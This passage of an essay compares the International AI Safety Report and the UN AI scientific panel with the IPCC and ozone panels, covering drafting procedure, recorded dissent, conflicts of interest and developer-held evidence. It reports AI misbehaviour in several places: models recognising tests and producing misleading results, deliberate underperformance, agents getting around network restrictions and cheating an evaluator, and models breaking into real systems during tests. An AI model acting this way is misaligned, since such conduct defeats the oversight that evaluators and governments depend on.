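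The same ozone treaty panels have worked on easy and hard problems under similar rules, which allows a rough test of how much procedure can achieve. With CFCs, companies found substitutes and governments followed the science closely. With methyl bromide, governments granted large exemptions for years, and with HFC-23 they have so far mostly asked for more analysis. The number of interests at stake probably explains the difference, since the procedure changed little between these cases.

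The procedure's effect is easier to see when some governments dislike a finding. Some would presumably have liked to soften the statement that HFC-23 emissions were up to eight times larger than expected, as others softened the IPCC's sentence on the price of solar power. Without line-by-line approval they had no chance to do so, and the figure was still in the assessment when the parties met in Kigali in November 2026.

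## How the two international AI assessments are written

No government negotiates the wording of either international AI assessment, so both are closer to the ozone panels than to the IPCC. One person has final responsibility for the International AI Safety Report, while the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI share responsibility for their panel's report.

### The International AI Safety Report

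World leaders at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for an evidence base on general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of tasks). Its writers have published an interim version and two full editions, each in time for the next summit.

| Edition | Published | Summit |
|---|---|---|
| Interim | May 2024 | Seoul |
| First full edition | January 2025 | Paris |
| Second full edition | February 2026 | New Delhi |

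The team also published two shorter Key Updates between the full editions, in October and November 2025. The first covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the second covered safeguards and risk management.

IPCC members would have had to agree an outline in plenary. Here the chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the writers had full discretion over the content. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how they produced the second edition:

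1. A team of more than 30 people, led by Bengio, two lead writers and three chapter leads, drafted the text.
2. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts.
3. The team combined the drafts, and three groups reviewed the result: an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society.
4. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate".

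Governments enter at the third step, through their nominees, who gave "technical feedback only". A nominee is meant to comment as an expert, whereas an IPCC focal point comments on behalf of a government, but the two roles can be hard to tell apart in practice. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists at least eight of the thirty countries' nominees as working for a ministry or government department, including an official of the US Department of Commerce. Japan's nominee came from Sony and Brazil's from the University of São Paulo. A civil servant who dislikes a sentence has to object on technical grounds, and the writers can reject the objection. The team does not appear to have published the comments, so outsiders cannot check how often this happens.

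Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which make some of the models being assessed. The previous year's reviewers included the Chinese developer Zhipu but not OpenAI. The 2026 list includes no Chinese developer.

Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the report, although according to a disclaimer it does not necessarily represent his views or anyone else's. With one person in charge, the team can settle disputes without a plenary and critics know who is responsible, but this also ties the report's standing to a single researcher. Mila, his institute in Montreal, and the UK AI Security Institute together supply the secretariat. Bengio wrote in 2025 that the British government had agreed the scientists should have complete independence.

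The team stopped writing on 5 December 2024. OpenAI then announced that a model called o3 had beaten all earlier models on several hard tests. The following January, Bengio used his position to add a signed note, leaving the chapters unchanged. He wrote that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought one of these results was out of reach. An IPCC author who received news that late would have had to leave it for the next assessment.

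Ministers write forewords to the report. The British and French ministers signed a joint foreword in 2025, and the British and Indian ministers each wrote their own in 2026. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used his to link AI safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. A government can therefore use a foreword to state its priorities without changing the report's findings.

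The United States is missing from the 2026 list of nominating countries, which is otherwise the same as the 2025 list. Bengio and colleagues don't explain the absence, but they introduce the list with the word "including", so it may be incomplete. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton still helped to write the report.

### Recording disagreement

The first full edition says that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Readers cannot tell from this general statement who disagrees with a particular finding. The interim version had at least described some of the disputes in the text.

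The 2026 edition handles disagreement about the future partly through scenarios and forecasts. It draws on research by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects numerical predictions from experts and experienced forecasters. A scenario describes one way events could go and need not include a probability, whereas a forecaster has to commit to a number that can turn out to be wrong.

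The executive summary describes several scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. Progress could slow or level off because data or energy runs short, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. Bengio and colleagues call all of these "plausible" and add that current trends are consistent with continued improvement. A minister who reads no further will know that the writers have ruled out very little, but not which path they think most likely.

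### Why the 2026 edition covers less

The second full edition covers only "emerging risks", defined as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, all of which had their own sections in 2025. The conclusion now comes on page 146 instead of page 214.

Bengio and colleagues say the change followed extensive consultation, and they give two reasons for it. Careful analysis is especially useful at the frontier because uncertainty is high there, and a narrower report would complement other work, including the UN panel's. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit, could have justified either scope, because it singled out risks at the frontier but also mentioned human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

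The division of labour makes sense in principle, but the UN panel had not yet met when the edition came out, so for several months neither body had an up-to-date assessment of the subjects the Safety Report had dropped. The new boundary is also a little arbitrary. The Safety Report still covers effects on jobs, although these depend at least as much on how employers use ordinary AI systems as on what the newest ones can do.

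### How the General Assembly set up its panel

In September 2024, governments promised a UN panel in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. They then had to agree on its design. Tony Oweke, who took part in the talks, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that developing countries wanted governments to have a link to the panel for giving administrative and governance guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Countries widely agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies.

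Governments left out most of the detailed rules for the AI panel because they could not agree on them. The panel has no plenary of governments to settle these rules later, so its co-chairs and vice-chairs must work out the rules of procedure themselves.

The restriction on military topics became stricter with each draft. An early version of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) mentioned the "non-military domain" only to describe the Compact. The next draft said that the resolution itself "does not touch" military AI. By 17 July 2025 the negotiators had extended the limit to the panel's own activities, and the final text kept their wording. The panel therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain, though it can still discuss the use of these technologies by terrorists and other groups.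 This boundary will be hard to keep because the same laboratory technique may serve both military and non-military purposes.

The UN General Assembly adopted the AI resolution, number 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States allowed this, although according to the UN's account of the meeting it cast the only vote against a different resolution that day, on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states.

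### The appointment of the members

An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 19 women and 21 men, with backgrounds in universities, companies and civil society. The Assembly had to approve them, and this time the United States asked for a recorded vote. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the United States strongly objected to the panel's creation.

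The UN General Assembly approved the 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 of the 193 member states cast no vote. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. Uruguay's delegate, who spoke for the main bloc of developing countries, regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter", according to the UN's record.

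The vote shows one advantage of using the General Assembly. It prefers consensus but can vote when a member insists, so a single government could not hold up the appointments. The IPCC's members have had no such way to settle their timetable dispute. Despite the American objection, two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are on the panel, which is the most the rules allow for one nationality.

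### Three months to a preliminary report

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and published their *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. In the three months they had for the work, they held a three-day plenary in person and more than 60 meetings online. The IPCC allows more than half that time for a single round of review. The panel mentions no outside review in its description of the process, and treats the report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts". That is a serious weakness in a document that governments were meant to use the following week. The panel was at least open about it, and put "preliminary" in the title.

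Panel members had help from three people at the United Nations University, who supported the editing and drafting, and from nine rapporteurs from bodies such as UNESCO and the UN human rights office. The drafting staff report to the panel on matters of content. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, although, according to Oweke, governments did not want it to have that job; they knew that UN agencies compete for mandates and money, and preferred to draw on a group of agencies that work on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

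### What "broad consensus" means

Under the disclaimer, members do not have to endorse every point. It describes their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

The clause protects members from being held to claims outside their field, so a specialist in African languages does not have to answer for a sentence about biological weapons. But readers cannot find out which points some members rejected, how many did so, or how much support a sentence needed to stay in. The technology panel for the ozone treaty, by contrast, must reflect its minority views.

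The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its task is to document both consensus and disagreement, but most of the disagreement it reports is between studies. One study found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI. Another, using Danish data, found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. The two studies may also have measured different things, and readers cannot tell whether any panel member raised that possibility.

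Near the end, the panel lists seven areas as examples of where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions":

- whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for whole economies
- how AI will affect the number and quality of jobs
- how far AI increases the risk of chemical or biological attacks by groups other than states
- how much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its whole life cycle
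- the full effects of the supply chain, from mining to the disposal of hardware
- whether laws, codes and other governance instruments work in practice
- how AI affects people's autonomy and, over time, whole societies.

The list partly serves the same purpose as the term "limited evidence" in an IPCC report, and it is more candid than many official documents. But it sorts whole topics, and a topic can contain both well-supported and poorly supported findings. On biological and chemical attacks, for example, the panel says studies show AI is lowering the expertise required, and in the same sentence calls the extent of the risk poorly understood. An IPCC team would have rated these statements separately.

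### One finding in two reports

Neither assessment sets out a scale for words such as "likely" or "plausible" where it describes its scope and process. The effect is clearest in their shared finding that some AI models can recognise when someone is testing them. If a model behaves better during a test than in real use, the test will make it look safer than it is.

| Where the finding appears | How it is worded |
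|---|---|
| Safety Report, 2026, key developments | It has "become more common" for models to tell tests from real-world use |
| UN panel, chapter on evidence | Models "may understand when they are being tested" |
| UN panel, executive summary | The ability of leading systems to recognise tests and produce misleading results is growing |

The Safety Report claims there is a trend. The UN panel's chapter could mean that some models recognise tests and others do not, or that researchers are unsure whether any do. The panel's executive summary removes that doubt and adds that the misleading results would favour the systems' "continued operation". IPCC authors would have had to explain why their summary was firmer than its underlying chapter. None of the three versions states how many models did this, how often, or how sure the writers were.

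The two international assessments are not independent, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers to the Safety Report and members of the UN panel. Two other panel members worked on the 2025 Safety Report, Hoda Heidari as a writer and Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee. The UN panel also cites the 2026 Safety Report for several claims, including its central "evidence dilemma", which is that policymakers can act before the evidence is in, or wait and perhaps find that it is too late. The overlap saves effort and may be unavoidable in a young field, but a mistake in the Safety Report could easily pass into the UN panel's work.

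### Four ways to divide the work

In both AI assessments, governments have most of their influence before the writing starts.

| | IPCC | Ozone panels | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Member governments agree the outline | The treaty's parties, though the panels can raise new matters | The 2023 summit set the subject; the chair and writers choose the scope | The General Assembly set the subject and excluded military AI; the panel chooses its topics |
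| Who writes | Authors chosen by the Bureau, mostly from nominations | Scientists and technical experts, many of the latter from industry | A team of more than 30 under the chair | The 40 members, with UN drafting support |
| Who consents to the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The experts themselves | The writing team, with final responsibility resting on the chair | The members, by "broad consensus" |
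| How dissent is shown | Ranges, confidence levels and descriptions in the text; governments can have objections recorded | The technology panel must reflect minority views | Descriptions of disputes, scenarios and a general statement that contributors disagree | A disclaimer, contrasting studies and a list of evidence gaps |

The arrangements in the AI columns are new. The UN panel has not yet produced a full annual report, and it could still adopt rules on dissent, which its founding resolution left out.

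### Money and conflicts of interest

Under resolution 79/325, candidates for the panel must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The UN General Assembly required voluntary donations to be made public but set no such requirement for members' interests. The panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body.

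Four of the forty members work mainly for large US technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Experts from rival companies can check one another on the ozone treaty's technology panel, but it is less clear that AI companies would correct each other on whether their products need more oversight.

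A week after the *Preliminary Report* appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had named its donors without giving amounts or conditions, and had published no declarations of its members' interests. They said these omissions were not evidence of capture. The article itself discloses that Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and that the website publishing it has received money from the Omidyar Network. Few people in this field lack such ties, which makes disclosing them more useful.

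The dispute became more serious on 25 September 2026, four days after the panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident. In a Byline Times investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, Ahmed (2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The panel maintains in its general guidance that disclosure and having members serve in a personal capacity help keep its advice impartial.

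Acknowledging a conflict does not mean admitting that it changed a finding. In the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI criticized OpenAI, concluding that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". Money could also influence an assessment in ways that no single sentence would reveal, such as through the choice of subjects. Outsiders could look for such a pattern if they had the members' declarations.

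### Disputes over emphasis

The critics of July 2026 also asked why the *Preliminary Report* gave more room to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of systems already in use. They noted that this matched the research interests of some prominent members of the panel. The panel says only that it focused on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, and does not explain how it ranked them. But the report devotes whole sections to human rights, children and neglected languages, so the imbalance is smaller than the criticism suggests.

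Tucker and colleagues' criticism of the evidence was better supported. The panel warns that companies design most of the tests of their own models, but it relies heavily on test scores and on forecasts from developers and groups close to them. Better evidence may not exist, but the panel could have marked which claims depended on these scores and forecasts.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to the panel's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", which leaves out the people who design and train them. He compared it with earlier definitions from the OECD and the European Union and saw a drift away from human responsibility. The definition is poor, but it shapes the rest of the report less than he suggests. Elsewhere, the panel traces harm to design and deployment decisions and points out that private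 firms make many of the important choices.

The September brief drew a similar complaint. Besides the breach of Hugging Face, it describes how OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions and cheated an evaluator. The panel relied on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR, and wider research. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a fault in the model. They objected to phrases such as "willingly took the risk", which attribute human motives to software, and wanted more attention to legal liability.

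The panel had tried to prevent this by noting in the brief that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. The two explanations are also compatible, since a company can be careless with a system that pursues the wrong goals. But the panel had to decide which one to put first, and it had no outside reviewers on record who might have questioned the choice.

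The brief says that some experts find human extinction plausible, that others think it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. Tucker and colleagues see this apparent neutrality as a way to justify concern about a contested risk. The brief does describe the dispute accurately, though readers might want to know how many experts hold each view and why. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* is an "advance unedited version", and the panel plans to post revised versions beside the old ones.

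The panel's leaders have been less restrained than its texts. The *Preliminary Report* states that the gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), co-chair Maria Ressa said that the risks, including those "to our species", were "too high". The UN Secretary-General urged leaders to act "without delay". Journalists will often quote such statements rather than a careful paragraph, as they did with Robert Watson's remarks on fossil fuels in Nairobi.

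### The Global Dialogue

The panel writes mainly for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. Resolution 79/325 created both. The first full Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the *Preliminary Report* came out. The Dialogue has no power to regulate. The panel has promised to take account of the Dialogue's outcomes and says it is ready to accept new tasks from governments.

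Governments can also question the co-chairs at the General Assembly up to twice a year. At one such meeting, according to the UN's transcript, the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, invited Bengio and Ressa to brief the members. These sessions let governments complain about a report but not edit it.

The panel's first comprehensive report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly may then decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, well before the current members' appointments end in February 2029.

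## Where the comparison with climate and ozone breaks down

The UN panel has ten months between its *Preliminary Report* and its first comprehensive one. The ozone panels take four years to produce an assessment, and the IPCC's sixth took about seven and a half. Climate and ozone scientists can work at this pace because the atmosphere changes slowly and its physics does not change, so most of what the IPCC wrote in 2021 is still true.

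### How quickly findings go out of date

Descriptions of what AI can do age much faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which the player must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Even going by the lower score, a description written that spring would have been badly wrong by the end of the year.

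The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study that measured the software tasks leading AI systems can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. The length of these tasks has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow from one hour to between three working weeks and two working years over a four-year ozone assessment cycle. It would roughly double or triple in six months, the time between the IPCC's 2021 literature cut-off and the approval of its summary. The trend may not last, but a panel cannot assume it will stop.

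The panel's own text shows the difficulty. In July it listed "executing complex or multi-step projects" among AI's remaining limitations, and wrote that at the current rate agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. The evaluation organisation METR (2026), in its progress report for June, had already described agents doing weeks of human work on one benchmark, which asks them to recreate complex programs in another language without seeing the original code. Also in July, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) described AI moving about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. In November a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code,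 according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

"Soon" was already out of date for some tasks on the day the panel published it, and by December the general statement about complex projects no longer held either. A narrower statement would have stayed accurate for longer. A computer can do much of the checking in all these examples, so they are weaker evidence about projects whose results people have to judge.

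Other findings in the same report, such as those on who owns the computing power, still hold. The parts that go out of date quickly could be updated on a separate schedule. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where experts generally agreed that new evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should trigger an update. The ozone panels did something similar when they issued interim findings on CFC-11. But working quickly can mean skipping outside review, as apparently happened with the UN panel's July report, and people at the workshop feared that the field has too few resources to keep up with new risks.

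### Evidence that belongs to the companies

Scientists discovered the unexpected CFC-11 emissions without asking manufacturers, because anyone with the right instruments could measure the gas in the air. The ozone treaty's technology panel relies on its industry members for information only companies have, but scientists can still detect emissions in the atmosphere if a company or government hides them.

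AI companies hold much of the basic evidence. According to the United Nations panel, government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share".

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much access to unpublished evidence can matter. Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026) in August 2026, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew on the internal version. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was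 weaker than the public evidence suggested. An assessment panel with only the public version would have rated the monitoring too highly and been unable to detect the error.

The report also estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public version put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a true figure above two "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. The public and private wordings do not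 contradict each other, but they would give a government different ideas of how much time it had.

Reviewers who see private evidence may be unable to pass it on. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. If a panel cited one of those, its traceable account would have to rely on METR's word for the redacted evidence.

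Companies can grant more access when they choose to. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their best internal models and private information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to Akinai's Japanese article *Anthropic Gives Six People at METR Employee-Level Access* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked under earlier terms that gave Anthropic a veto, though it removed nothing from their review.

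Outsiders can also lead a company to evidence it did not know it had. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. While collecting transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

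*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at will. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to dismiss its findings, because METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In its review of the company's February report, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

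Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that investigators should publish enough of their evidence for outside scientists to form their own views and judge the investigators. Six weeks later, the redactions in METR's November assessment showed that even a well-placed investigator was far from being able to publish that much.

### No shared theory or models

Climate scientists disagree about clouds, but they work from the same physics of energy and heat. The IPCC drew its first rough estimate of climate sensitivity from that physics. Research groups around the world have also built it into models, which they can run on the same scenario to compare the results. Temperature records and evidence of past climates help show which models go wrong.

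Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system's abilities turn into harm. Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals for modelling this. One breaks a scenario into steps, such as the stages of a cyberattack, estimates the chance of success at each, and combines those estimates with how often attackers try and how much damage they do. The other estimates the chance that a risk crosses a set threshold. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that feed into it. Experts have not agreed which kind of model suits which risk, and two groups that modelled the same scenario in different ways would have trouble comparing their answers.

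A single assumption can also change the estimated risk several-fold. Suppose an attack has four steps, and an attacker with AI help has a 50% chance at each. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 6% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If one underlying ability decides all four, an attacker who completes the first step completes the rest, and the attack succeeds 50% of the time. Most current models assume independence. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, because AI abilities tend to improve together. Modelling how factors depend on each other takes much more work, since five factors form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

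Insurers can test a flood model against flood records. The AI catastrophes that most concern these researchers have not happened, and the records of near misses are poor. Modellers therefore depend heavily on expert judgement, but few people know both AI and a field such as biosecurity well. Some groups have tried using AI models in place of the missing experts, so the systems being assessed contribute to their own assessment.

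AI researchers do not agree among themselves either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers from late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Participants who were instead asked when machines could fully automate every occupation gave a 50% chance by 2116, although the two questions describe almost the same event. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of advanced AI leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey is three years old, and many of these researchers must have changed their forecasts since. But the 69-year gap came from how the question was worded, so progress in AI would not necessarily close it.

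The United Nations panel found a similar spread in economics. Conservative forecasts have AI raising productivity by less than 1% over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation output grows roughly tenfold. The panel also cites a recent survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and experienced forecasters. Most of their disagreement remained when they considered the same scenario for AI progress, because they differed over how labour markets would absorb it, and better forecasts of AI's abilities would not settle that question.

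Jackson and colleagues suggest that modellers build several models on different assumptions and compare them, as climate scientists do. Confidence should rise if the estimates agree, and any differences show which assumptions matter. Models that give different estimates of the size of a risk may still rank safeguards in the same order, and that ranking could be enough for a government deciding which safeguard to adopt.

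Comparing models is sensible, but their agreement counts for little when they all omit something important, as the ozone models did before 1985. AI risk models that relied on the same benchmarks and the same few experts could likewise share an error. Ozone scientists discovered their mistake through measurements of the air. AI modellers can check parts of a model, for instance with trials that measure how much an AI system helps beginners with a task, but for the largest risks they have no outcomes to compare with the model's final estimate.

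### When a model can recognise a test

Measuring carbon dioxide does not change how it behaves, but both international AI assessments warn that AI models may recognise when they are being tested. The UN panel adds that a model could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, whether or not a person told it to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

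Experts can disagree about what an AI test result means. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found that newer Claude models behaved better in the institute's tests than an earlier one. They disagree about whether the models improved because they were trained better or because they recognized the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

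AI tests also become less useful over time. Models may have seen the answers during training, and a test can no longer distinguish the best models once they all score close to 100%. Scientists can use the same measurement of CFC-11 for decades, but the strongest model was close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3 within eight months.

Other industries have also sold products that could detect tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected an official emissions test and cut pollution only while it lasted. Researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on the road. The closest equivalent for AI is to monitor how models behave in ordinary use, which the United Nations panel recommends along with incident reports. The panel also describes tools that examine a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty. Volkswagen's critics could hire a car and drive it, but AI companies hold most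 records of how people use their models, and outsiders need the developer's permission to inspect the inside of a closed model. A panel therefore often lacks the access it needs to get around test recognition.

A car's software also followed rules that engineers had written and investigators could eventually read. Researchers cannot yet tell by inspecting an AI model whether it classified a situation as a test, so it is hard to know whether a better-disguised test has worked.

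### Findings that nobody should print in full

The IPCC can publish its evidence along with its conclusions because nobody can use sea level data to cause a flood. Publishing the full evidence on AI and biological weapons could be dangerous, because the most convincing proof that an AI system helps people build these weapons would also show an attacker where it helps.

This makes vague findings hard to interpret. When the UN panel says that the extent of the risk from biological attacks is poorly understood, a reader cannot tell how much of the vagueness comes from weak evidence and how much from caution about publishing.

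Participants in the workshop on risk modelling favoured disclosure in tiers. The public would get the general findings, while trusted technical bodies would also see the detailed scenarios and numbers. Jackson and colleagues note that the structure of a model is often more useful to others than its exact numbers, which tend to be more sensitive. They also note that a company that discloses a danger before anyone has a remedy may face lawsuits or damage to its reputation.

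Tiers would let more people check a finding, but they conflict with how the IPCC and the UN panel work. Countries trust an assessment partly because the panel's members come from many countries and any government can examine the evidence. A group small enough to keep a secret would exclude most governments, which would then have to accept its findings without seeing the evidence.

The problem is smaller for cybersecurity, where secrecy can be temporary. Evidence about a software bug is much safer to publish after users have installed a fix, whereas the human body's vulnerabilities can't be patched in the same way. Mozilla, for example, fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026 with help from advanced AI models, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and published an account of the work in May.

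Readers who cannot see a redacted passage may also struggle to tell whether it was removed for safety or for profit. When Anthropic removes information that could speed up its rivals, it protects its lead. If faster AI development is dangerous, as many of the company's staff believe, the same redaction may protect the public too.

### Firms, states and experts

According to the United Nations panel, private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, those in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13. The United States and China together had 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters of AI computers.

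Concentration of this kind can even help an assessment, as it did with CFCs once DuPont had decided to stop making them. But chemical companies could expect to sell the substitutes. If assessors found the most capable AI models too dangerous to deploy, their makers would have no obvious replacement to sell, although a rival with a safer model might welcome the finding.

Fossil fuels are in some ways a harder case than AI. They have many more producers, and governments own some of the largest. Several of these governments take part in the IPCC's approval sessions, where they can directly dispute a sentence about oil or coal. No AI company can dispute the UN AI panel's text in this way, though a few of the panel's members work for large technology firms.

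AI companies have more influence over who counts as an expert than oil companies do in climate science. Most climate scientists work for universities and public institutes, so a climate assessment could be written without anyone from an oil company. The UN panel lists engineering talent, data and computing power among the things that a few AI firms control. Excluding everyone who has worked for these firms or taken their money would remove many of the people who understand the newest systems. Rival companies corrected each other on the ozone treaty's technology panel, but assessors can't count on AI companies to do the same if they all want light regulation.

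AI developers, however, have mixed incentives when they describe the risks of their systems. Jackson and colleagues expect them to play down those risks for commercial and geopolitical reasons, as many fossil fuel producers did. Yet Cotra points out that some of the industry's researchers and leaders now think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to slow development. Oil companies, by contrast, seldom asked the world to use less oil. The AI warnings may be sincere, but they also advertise how powerful the products are. Assessors therefore cannot correct for bias by assuming that every company understates its risks.

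The United States and China dominate AI, and they are also the largest emitters of carbon dioxide. But in climate science, even a small country can measure its own rainfall and coastline, and its scientists can contribute those data to an IPCC chapter. According to the UN panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable AI models. They can join a consensus about these models but have little evidence of their own to contribute.

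### Differences of degree and of kind

A difference is one of degree if money, law or faster work would close it using methods that climate and ozone assessors already have. Speed is one such difference, because shorter reports and more staff would reduce the delay, though probably not remove it. Conflicts of interest are another, and climate and ozone panels have had to manage them since they began.

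Anyone can sample the air, but AI companies control access to their servers. The law could change this difference in access to evidence. The ozone treaty requires governments to report on the chemicals they make and trade, and the United Nations panel notes that medicines and aircraft already undergo independent assessment. Governments could demand the same of AI companies. Anthropic's agreement with METR is voluntary for now, but it shows that close access is practical.

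The lack of theory is easier to remedy for some AI risks than for others. For cyberattacks, researchers can collect incidents, run trials and improve their models over time, much as climate scientists did. For a catastrophe that has never happened, they can test some of the steps that could lead to it but not the whole sequence. Climate scientists have a milder version of this problem with the collapse of ice sheets, because they can study how ice behaved in the distant past.

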